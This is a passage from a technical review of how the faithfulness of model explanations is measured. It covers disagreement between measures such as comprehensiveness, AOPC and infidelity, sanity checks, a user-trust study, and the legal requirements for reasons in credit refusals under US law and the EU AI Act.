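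Zhou and Shah tested this objection and concluded that their results largely dispel it. Their optimised explanations needed the fewest removals to change the model's decision (25.2% of the words, against 28.1% for LIME). But they scored 0.438 on rank correlation with single-word removals, below LIME's 0.527. Occlusion scored 1.000, as it does by definition. A cut-off of 0.5 on this correlation would reject the optimised explanations, which had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

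They also ran tests with known answers by giving reviews random labels and inserting text that revealed the label. The optimised explanations and LIME both identified single inserted words perfectly. When only one class had an inserted sentence, 92% of the optimised explanations' top-ranked words were correct, against 84% of LIME's. When both classes had one, LIME did better (72% against 67%). The search had therefore produced meaningful explanations, but its clear lead on the target measure did not hold consistently in these tests.

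#### Training an explainer on the correlation

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce explanations with a high faithfulness correlation. They argue that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once and could serve as the missing ground truth. Their proof assumes that a single set of scores has the highest possible correlation for every collection of subsets.

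A single interaction can violate that assumption. In the credit model, the scores that fit single removals perfectly have a negative correlation for pairs. The Shapley scores are the best possible for pairs, but their correlation for single removals is negative. Shanklin and colleagues also show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

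Guo and colleagues report the highest overall faithfulness for their network on ten measures across 12 tasks. They had used the same ten measures to select the explanations the network learned from, so the result confirms that the training worked but is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

#### Training an explainer on removal curves

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, optimises insertion and deletion curves directly by training a network to rank an image's pixels. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original prediction. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. RISE is an older method that hides random parts of an image.

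| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM had the best result on three of the four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16. So training an explainer to optimise a measure doesn't guarantee the best attainable score, and the explainer's score can't be used as the top of a scale. Møller and colleagues think Ra-NEM can miss the best score because their network predicts each ranking in one pass, without checking it against the classifier's output for that image.

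The level also depends on the replacement rule. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when the test replaced pixels with zero and 0.261 when it blurred them. Ra-NEM remained ahead of RISE and integrated gradients under every rule tested, but it would meet a cut-off of 0.4 under only one of these two rules.

They checked Ra-NEM in two other ways. On ResNet50, it changed the classifier's decision by removing 16.8% of the image, against 24.2% for RISE. Its rankings also changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights, so Ra-NEM hadn't merely learned to outline objects. But they ran no test in which the correct explanation was known. The first check is another removal test, with a replacement rule also used in Ra-NEM's training, and the second shows only that the rankings depend on the classifier.

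Such a test would be especially useful because Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from steps at which the images were unnatural. An explainer trained on that curve may partly be learning how the classifier responds to images that will never occur in use.

#### Changing the model instead of the explanation

When the model is fixed, an optimised score still supports the narrow claim that removing these features in this order changes the output quickly under this replacement rule. It isn't good evidence for any broader claim until the explanation passes a test that wasn't used to produce it. For example, a bank could choose its explanations by comprehensiveness, then check them with a planted field and a replacement rule it hadn't used to choose them.

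Even the narrow claim loses its value if a developer can change the model as well. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* used a detector for missing words to raise LIME's combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency score on BoolQ to the maximum possible.

Madsen and colleagues also change the model, but for a better reason. Like Hase and colleagues, they train it on incomplete texts, masking between 0% and 100% of the words in half of each batch. They then use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts resemble the model's training data, before searching for the explanation with the best result. A high score from this procedure is more credible. A lender that reports a score close to the best attainable should therefore also have to show how its model was trained to treat missing information.

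## Studies of whether the measures agree with one another

Checking an explanation on a second measure helps only if one knows how the two measures are related. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example where two measures produce opposite results. Four methods explained how a small network classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Word omission, which scores each word by how much the output drops when that word is removed, ranked first on sufficiency, and LIME ranked last. The second measure was the share of top-ranked words that must be removed to change the decision. On that measure, LIME ranked first and word omission ranked last. If a cut-off accepted only one of the four explanations, LIME's would pass on the second measure and fail on sufficiency.

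### How closely the measures agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 photographs, they computed the faithfulness estimate, using 100 pixels, and two versions of AOPC, one that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. The table shows how these measures correlated across the photographs. Deep Taylor decomposition traces the output back through the network layer by layer, and the edge detector doesn't use the network.

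| Method | Faithfulness estimate and AOPC (highest first) | Faithfulness estimate and AOPC (lowest first) | The two versions of AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Edge detector | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

When the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, a good explanation produces a small drop, so measures that agreed would have strongly negative correlations in the last two columns. The negative values in the middle column therefore show weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a sign of disagreement. The measures conflict in the last column. For SHAP, the photographs with the best results on one version of AOPC tended to have the worst on the other. This is probably because the network's output falls easily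 for some photographs whichever pixels are removed, which raises both values. Normalising each value by the best and worst attainable for that photograph, as Edin and colleagues do, would probably remove much of this effect.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked nine attribution methods and three dummy explanations on six faithfulness measures, averaging each measure over 2,000 photographs. They used two networks for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10. The faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate, which test nearly the same thing, ranked the explanations similarly on ImageNet (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.82 for one network and 0.73 for the other). But no pair of faithfulness measures had a significant correlation in all three settings. This is limited evidence that the measures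 disagree, because with only 12 explanations to rank and a correction for multiple tests, moderate agreement can easily fail to reach significance.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared PGI, ablation and bottleneck distance on one synthetic and four public tabular datasets and found little consensus. PGI is the average change in output when noise shifts the top features. Ablation perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. Bottleneck distance favours whichever set of explanations most resembles the other sets, so, as Barr and colleagues point out, it will pick a poor set if most of the candidates are poor. Its disagreement with the other two measures is therefore weak evidence about their quality, but PGI and ablation also disagreed with each other.

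### How consistent each measure is

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed a test from psychometrics. They treated each photograph as a separate rater of the attribution methods and checked whether the resulting rankings agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement among these rankings to the disagreement that random rankings would produce. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with the highest-scoring pixels removed first. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. For the faithfulness estimate, alpha was 0.18 with the edge detector and 0.04 without it.

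Sampling error probably explains some of the faithfulness estimate's poor result. With 100 pixels per photograph, its margin of error is about ±0.2, and every method's average was close to zero. The ranking of methods on any one photograph was therefore largely due to chance. AOPC had no such sampling error when the test replaced pixels with the average colour, yet its alpha was still low.

A low alpha can also reflect real differences between cases. The bank's second model counts missed payments only for applicants with incomes below 50,000 dollars. It has an exact attribution for richer applicants but not for some poorer ones, so even a perfect measure could rank two methods differently in the two groups. Whether the variation comes from the measure or the explanations, a method's good average score is a poor reason to accept its explanation of a particular case.

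The settings also affect consistency. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the two sets of AOPC values had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77, although the test removed the same pixels both times. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random replacement. Of their six measures, only the one that deletes whole patches ranked the methods similarly under all four. For pixel-by-pixel deletion, some rank correlations between replacements were below 0.2.

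Barr and colleagues found a similar problem with the number of features PGI perturbs. They ran integrated gradients with several baselines on a dataset of spam emails. One baseline scored best when PGI perturbed up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41. They note that no theory determines how many features to perturb, so a developer could choose the number that favours a preferred explanation.

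### Telling real explanations from worthless ones

Two measures can agree and both be wrong, so Chan and colleagues tested how often each measure gives a real explanation a better value than random scores for the same text. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two models. The real explanations came from six variants of LIME, word omission, gradients and integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the datasets, along with the number of times a test must run the model.

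| Measure | Real explanation rated better, BERT | Real explanation rated better, small network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
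| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure does badly because removing one word rarely changes a decision, and ties count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did about as well as any other measure and needed few runs of the model.

The result for single-word removals is partly guaranteed, because word omission gets its scores from those same removals and so always has a correlation of 1. If word omission supplied a sixth of the pairs, the correlation favoured the real explanation in only about 60% of the remaining pairs for BERT and 65% for the small network. But two of the other variants discard the signs of the scores, which puts any signed correlation at a disadvantage.

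These percentages would equal the measures' accuracy only if every real explanation were better than its random counterpart. Chan and colleagues prove that the error from this assumption is small if exceptions are rare, but they don't measure how often exceptions occur. If one real explanation in six were worse than random scores, a measure that was right 90% of the time would get only 77%.

Even so, the overlap is a serious problem for a cut-off on single explanations. Suppose that, for a given text, the values of real and random explanations follow bell curves of equal width, and that a real one scores better than a random one 77% of the time. A cut-off strict enough to reject 95% of random explanations would also reject nearly three in four real ones.

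#### Dummy explanations

Stassin and colleagues used three dummy explanations that ignore the model: a map of random numbers, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. All three should therefore rank near the bottom, but no faithfulness measure consistently put them there. Pixel-by-pixel deletion and patch deletion both ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. A measure of whether the output rises steadily as features are restored ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

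The random map probably did well because scattered replacement pixels soon make a photograph unnatural. The blob's good result may be valid, however, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the blob often covers pixels that the network uses. A removal test checks whether the marked pixels matter, so a map that marks the right ones by luck can pass.

#### Explanations swapped between inputs

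Barr and colleagues tested the measures on a logistic regression with synthetic data, so they knew each feature's exact contribution. They swapped a growing share of the explanations between inputs, which should make the scores steadily worse. Ablation scores did worsen as more explanations were swapped. Bottleneck distance hardly distinguished the sets of explanations until half had been swapped, and PGI didn't follow the expected order.

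PGI may not be at fault. In a logistic regression, the relative effects of small shifts in the features depend on the coefficients, not on the features' values. The explanations were coefficients multiplied by values, so one input's explanation can be as good a guide to the coefficients as another's, and swapping them need not lower PGI. In that case, PGI was measuring something the explanations weren't meant to show.

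### Faulty instruments or different claims

If the measures are all meant to capture the same property, their disagreement means that at least some of them are poor, and researchers should find out which. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a tool called MetaQuantus, which checks whether a measure's results stay much the same under slight noise and change under serious disruption. Neither check requires a known correct explanation. A measure could pass both and still test something the user doesn't care about.

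Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, so disagreement is to be expected. They describe a measure by three components:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

The comparisons, ν, specify which altered inputs the test uses and how often each one occurs. The assessment, ℓ, measures how well the model's response to an altered input ω supports the explanation e. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines these assessments into one number.

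Comprehensiveness, for example, makes one comparison: it measures how much the output drops when the listed features are removed from the input. AOPC measures the same drop but averages it over increasingly long lists. The faithfulness correlation makes one comparison for each random subset and combines the results with Pearson's coefficient instead of an average.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some test whether the attribution scores track changes in the output. Others test whether disturbing the top features changes the output, or whether keeping those features preserves it. ROAR can't be written in this form because it retrains the model.

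#### A proof that the rankings can be reversed

Their proof uses a model with four features whose output is 1 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The proof compares three explanations, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the top two features of each.

| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
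|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one measure. With cut-offs of 0.05 for infidelity, 0.68 for sufficiency and 0.80 for comprehensiveness, each would pass only one of the three tests.

Explanation A predicts every single-feature drop exactly, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 0.05. The first feature matters a lot, but only in combination with others. In a model without interactions, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of any list add up to the same total, the full output minus the blank one, so the two measures always rank lists the same way. Strong disagreement between them on a real model suggests interactions, and a user learns more from both values than from their average.

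The proof shows only that such reversals can happen. How often they happen is a matter for experiments like Chan and colleagues'.

#### Which reading fits the evidence

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People may hold different theories of what faithfulness is, they may make a shared but incomplete requirement precise in different ways, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue against the third on the grounds that their scheme reproduces each measure's formula exactly, so the measures must define different quantities. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a good proxy and a bad proxy for the same property also have different formulas, and rewriting both in a common form can't show which proxy is good.

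Their account explains the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and probably PGI's failure on swapped explanations. It doesn't explain why AOPC and SHAP's results would depend on how easily the model's output for a photograph falls, or justify a deletion test that ranks a random map highly. Removing pixels in the random map's order may lower the output quickly, but people take a heat map to mean much more than that.

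Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for attribution methods that disagree, and it also works for measures. The user first checks that both measures use the same output and the same division into features, then gives them the same replacement rule, and then repeats each with more draws. If the conflict disappears with more draws, it was sampling error. If it remains after all these steps, the measures are probably testing different claims, and the user has to decide which one matters.

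### Using several measures together

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a single measure, and recent studies often follow this advice. Pereira and colleagues, for example, used five measures, including two for faithfulness. But a user who wants a verdict on an explanation needs a rule for combining the measures.

Suppose a good explanation has an 80% chance of passing each of three measures, a random one has a 25% chance, and the results are independent. Requiring an explanation to pass all three would accept 51% of good explanations and 2% of random ones. Requiring it to pass at least two would accept 90% of good explanations and 16% of random ones. The stricter rule makes sense if a false explanation would do serious harm, and the looser one if people will check the explanation anyway.

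Real measures aren't independent, though. Three measures that remove pixels by turning them black can all give wrong results on the same photograph, so passing all three may be little stronger evidence than passing one. Stassin and colleagues also found near-duplicates among measures of other properties. Two measures of how concise an explanation is had rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00, so including both in an average would count conciseness twice.

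Averaging the measures also lets a good score on one hide a bad score on another. It is safer to choose measures that test the claims readers will take from the explanation, and to require a pass on each. If a list of reasons is meant to be both necessary and nearly enough for the decision, it should pass both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If no one will read the list as nearly enough, it doesn't need to pass sufficiency.

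### Checks for stability and dependence on the model

Other checks test properties that a faithful explanation might be expected to have. One is stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, propose a stability check for tabular data that comes with a cut-off:

1. Create at least 100 slightly altered versions of the input, moving its values towards those of nearby real cases so that the versions stay natural.
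2. Discard any version for which the predicted class changes.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the original explanation and each version's explanation, and average the results.
4. Predict the same average from the results for neighbouring cases.

If both averages reach 0.80, the explanation counts as robust. If its own average does but the predicted one doesn't, it is uncertain, and if its own average falls short, it is not robust. (Vascotto and colleagues state that the average lies between 0 and 1, but rank correlations can be as low as −1.)

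They report that 0.80 works well on most of their eight datasets. To validate the check, they look at whether robust cases are those on which three similarly accurate networks predict the same class. This connects stability with agreement between models but doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable for good reason. The bank's second model might refuse two heavily indebted applicants with incomes of 49,000 and 51,000 dollars, but count missed payments only against the one earning 49,000. Their explanations should differ, and a stability cut-off could reject them for that difference. The middle verdict, "uncertain", is useful here because it prompts the bank to look more closely.

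Adebayo and colleagues introduced another pair of checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the model's weights with random values, layer by layer or all at once. The second trains the model on shuffled labels. The explanation should change in both cases, since otherwise it can't depend on what the model learned. Two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check.

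Stassin and colleagues' dummies show what each kind of check misses:

| Dummy explanation | Stability under small changes to the image | Change when the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Bad result | Good result |
| Fixed central blob | Best possible result | Bad result |
| Edge detector | Bad result | Bad result |

The random map changes when the weights are altered only because it changes on every run. A fairer version of the weight check would run each method twice on the unaltered model and require that altering the weights change the map more than rerunning the method does.

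Together, the two kinds of check catch all three dummies, but they would miss an explanation with every sign reversed. If a faithful attribution gives income 10 points and debt 2, the reversed one gives them −10 and −2. The reversed attribution is just as stable and depends just as much on the weights, but it is wrong about every feature. These checks can therefore rule an explanation out, but one that passes must still be tested for faithfulness before it is accepted.

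### What a reporting checklist can settle

Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first items cover the model, the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the replacement rule, the sampling, the method's mathematical properties and the approximation error. The last three are the result of a weight or label check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known weaknesses that apply. They describe the checklist as a proposal that no standards body has adopted.

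The checklist would prevent some of the confusion in the studies above, because a reader could see whether two results used the same replacement rule. But it sets no cut-offs, and it lets researchers choose their faithfulness measure, so they could try several and report only the one with the best result.

One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports describes SHAP scores for a model that predicts the probability of default, with an infidelity of 0.012. The square root of that is 0.11, so estimates of the change in probability from these scores are typically off by about 11 percentage points. The report doesn't state whether that error is acceptable, or whether anyone converted SHAP's whole contributions into the per-unit scores that infidelity requires. It also omits the stability measure that the checklist requires.

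Shanklin and colleagues would also have researchers justify their choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation. Requiring researchers to write this justification before computing any results would make it harder for them to choose a measure just because their explanation passes it. For the sample report, they would have to explain why small random changes to an applicant's record are the right comparison, and how large an error in the predicted probability a lender could tolerate.

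## What users, lenders and regulators need from an explanation

The size of the error a lender can tolerate in an explanation depends partly on whether anyone would notice it. If readers gave less weight to unfaithful explanations, a bank could print a faithfulness score beside each explanation and let readers decide how much to trust it.

### Whether people use a faithfulness score

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, gave people a score for how faithful an explanation is to the model. Their F-score (unrelated to the F1 score) treats the explanation as a simple model. It is the share of altered inputs on which the explanation's output matches the real model's, either exactly or within a distance the user chooses.

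The F-score depends on what counts as agreement. The bank's second model has three features and so seven possible removals. The Shapley scores predict three of them exactly and are off by 10 points on the other four. If a prediction must be within 5 points to agree, the F-score is 0.43. If it only has to give the same decision, the F-score is 1, because every prediction falls on the correct side of the 50-point limit.

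The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Their three tasks were to tell male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. For each task they saw four images, supposedly classified by four different models that were all 97% accurate. Each image came with a highlighted region, either relevant or irrelevant, and an F-score, either very high or very low (such as 0.95 or 0.05). Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

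Han and colleagues created experts by teaching both groups to recognise the two species, but only the students to tell the sexes apart. They taught neither group about X-rays, on which the doctors were already the experts. The table shows how much each change raised trust, and an asterisk marks results that were significant after correction for 36 tests.

| Group and task | High F-score, relevant region | High F-score, irrelevant region | Relevant region, high F-score | Relevant region, low F-score |
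|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What changed* | *F-score, low to high* | *F-score, low to high* | *Region, irrelevant to relevant* | *Region, irrelevant to relevant* |
| Laypeople (doctors, butterfly sexes) | 0.45 | 0.80* | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Laypeople (students, X-rays) | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Experts (students, butterfly sexes) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.50* | 1.05* |
| Experts (doctors, X-rays) | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.81* | 1.11* |

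Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on agreement with what they know. The evidence about experts is strong, since the region had a significant effect in all eight tests on them. The claim about laypeople depends on one significant result out of four, and the students hardly responded to the F-score on X-rays. The description of the lay groups also looks wrong. Han and colleagues write that they kept only laypeople who misclassified all four images. If the 22 doctors had been guessing, one or two would have done so, but the p-values imply that about 20 stayed in the butterfly analysis.

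They call the experts' behaviour a cognitive bias, which is only partly fair. A faithful explanation that highlights the wrong region is a good reason to reject a model. A higher F-score should therefore lower an expert's trust when the region is wrong and raise it when the region is right, and the two effects may cancel out on average. The last column gives better evidence of bias. When the F-score is 0.05, the highlighted region reveals very little about the model, yet doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the region was right. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat map was "more important than any F value stats".

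Every explanation in Han and colleagues' study came with its score, so participants never had to spot an unfaithful one unaided. The models were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlighted regions by hand. They tested only extreme F-scores, so they could not find the level at which trust changes. They measured whether people would recommend a model, but participants made their own diagnoses before seeing the explanation, so any effect on those diagnoses is unknown. Correll and colleagues measured decisions, but their displays contained no attribution scores.

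Han and colleagues want simple faithfulness measures for end users, but their own results suggest that a number beside the heat map would not be enough, since the doctors gave such a number limited weight. A hospital or bank would do better to show readers only the explanations that pass its cut-off.

### What a credit refusal must explain

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The detailed rules are known as Regulation B. Under the official interpretation of those rules, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB doesn't require a particular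 number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help.

Shanklin and colleagues point out two further requirements for scoring systems. The reasons may include only factors that the system scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. The notice therefore lists the features that matter most, but not the size of their effects.

A correlation is a poor test of such a selection. In the bank's first model, the drops for the applicant's income, missed payments and debt are 10, 20 and 2 points. Suppose an explanation scores them 20, 10 and 2. The letter would still give the right two reasons, but the correlation between the scores and the drops is only 0.39. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject this explanation, although it is good enough for the letter.

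A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is stricter. When a lender uses a credit score from a consumer report, it must disclose the key factors behind that score "in the order of their importance based on their effect", so the swapped explanation would fail. A lender subject to both laws could therefore need to test the top features for one disclosure and the ranking for the other.

#### The circulars and the 2026 rule

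In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse decisions even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't just tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons that many of them use if the model used something else. For example, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful as a reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

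These examples concern what counts as one feature, which matters for attributions. A method can assign a perfectly accurate score to "purchasing history", and the customer may still not know which purchases counted against him. Removal tests would not reveal this problem because they use whatever features the user has defined.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The legal effect was probably small, because the circulars imposed no requirements on lenders and the rule against ticking the closest listed reason comes from Regulation B's commentary. But lenders have lost the circulars' worked examples, which were the clearest official indication of how specific a reason must be.

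Regulation B changed in 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported to Congress in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) that the new rule took effect on 21 July and amended the provisions on discouraging applicants, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that lenders must still give reasons and still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two non-profit groups sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. Because the rule did not change the duty to give reasons, lenders would owe applicants the same reasons whichever side wins.

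Colorado is adding a different kind of protection. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant who can see all this data can find a wrong entry even if the letter doesn't mention it, so she depends less on the attribution being right.

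### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference profile.
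3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using Shapley averaging. The score here is the log-odds of default.
4. List the factors with the largest contributions.

Grouping related features can change the main reasons a bank gives for a decision. Suppose a model without interactions gives an applicant 6 points of risk for income, 5 for debt and 4 for each of three measures of credit history. If the bank treats the three measures separately, the top two reasons are income and debt, but if it groups them, credit history contributes 12 points and comes first.

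#### The reference applicant

Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons to use a reference close to the standard for approval. A refusal letter has to explain why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it should show her where she fell short. One method suggested in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, including the nearest point at which the decision would change. But their example uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, which may be far from the borderline.

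The argument is persuasive, but its legal support is weaker than it looks, because the interpretation's other suggested method uses the average of all applicants. A borderline reference can also hide an important factor. Suppose the bank compares its refused applicant with a barely approved one who has an income of 50,000 dollars, two missed payments and 12,500 dollars of debt, and who scores exactly 50. Income now accounts for 5 points of the 6-point gap, debt for 1 and missed payments for none. The letter would list income and debt but not missed payments, even though clearing them would lower her score by 20 points. With the earlier reference, the letter would list missed payments first.

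Both attributions are exact, and each has a correlation of 1 with the drops measured against its own reference, so the bank cannot use a cut-off on the correlation to decide which letter to send. The borderline comparison gives better advice to someone who wants to qualify soon, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

#### Joint effects

Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether to use Shapley averaging. It avoids counting a joint effect in full for several factors, but it can leave out the factor whose correction would help the applicant most, as their four-factor example showed. The regulation requires no particular method. Listing the factors with the largest individual effects instead would miss redundant problems.

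The factors with the highest Shapley scores always maximise one version of the faithfulness correlation, so that version can't serve as an independent check on the letter. For the applicant in the four-factor example, the best two-reason letter scores only 0.69 on this version, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject every letter the bank could send.

Other companies offer tools for the same purpose. FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested such tools in 2023 with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria for assessing the reasons. A lender that wants to rely on such a test therefore has to check that the test's criterion matches the claim in the lender's letters.

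### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output properly, and Article 14 requires human oversight that guards against undue reliance on it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, points out that critical infrastructure is exempt from this right.

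Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires explanation methods such as SHAP. Krutský and colleagues argue that faithfulness is essential whatever the use, because an unfaithful explanation is useless at best. They add that an explanation for someone refused a loan should also be easy to understand and suggest what to change. They don't propose a minimum level for any of these properties.

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European specialists in law, compliance and AI. Several complained that the Act doesn't define what counts as transparent, and feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy it. Only eight of the 50 people contacted were interviewed, which is too few to represent a profession. Their requests also conflict to some extent, since they wanted explicit standards but also explanations tailored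 to each sector and user. A single number would be an explicit standard but wouldn't allow for differences between sectors and users.

#### A score for compliance

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, come closest to a number. They rate ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then revised all of them after consulting the literature. Each property also gets a legal weight, λ, for each part of the Act: 1 if they judge it mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. The result for each group is a weighted average,

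$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s \times \text{rating}_s / 5}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

and the compliance score is the plain average of the groups' results. A method gets zero if it can't produce the right kind of explanation, as when the law asks about one decision and the method describes only the whole model.

For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, so its compliance score is 0.80. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a short if-then rule, comes second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build sets of rules, has 0.67.

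These scores are unsafe as a cut-off because averaging lets a high rating on one property offset a low rating on another. Anchors comes second because of its brevity, although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory under Article 86. A method that gave every refused applicant the single reason "income", whatever the model did, would have the lowest rating for faithfulness but the highest for stability, resistance to manipulation and brevity. Its score would be (0.20 + 1.00 + 1.00)/3, or 0.73, higher than every method except SHAP. Requiring a separate minimum for each property would exclude it.

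The score also applies to the method as a whole rather than to individual explanations. A bank that uses SHAP would report 0.80 for every model and every applicant, even though SHAP's measured faithfulness varies widely between datasets. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their top rating for SHAP assumes exact calculation, and that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful.

They changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings stayed the same, but they didn't vary the 1-to-5 ratings, which are more subjective. They set no pass mark and warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance, so the score is best used to shortlist methods for testing.

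### Letting the cost of a mistake set the cut-off

Neither Regulation B nor the AI Act sets a minimum value for any measure of faithfulness. An organisation that wants a cut-off has to justify its own, and it can start from the harm a wrong explanation would cause.

Suppose an engineer at the bank is looking for the cause of a wrong prediction, and an attribution suggests a faulty data field. Checking the field takes one hour, while finding the fault without a lead takes ten. Let p be the probability that the lead is right. If she tries it, she spends one hour plus, when it is wrong, the ten hours she would have spent anyway. That is worthwhile if

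$$1 + 10(1-p) < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.10$$

A lead that is wrong four times in five is still worth trying. She also finds out within an hour whether it was wrong.

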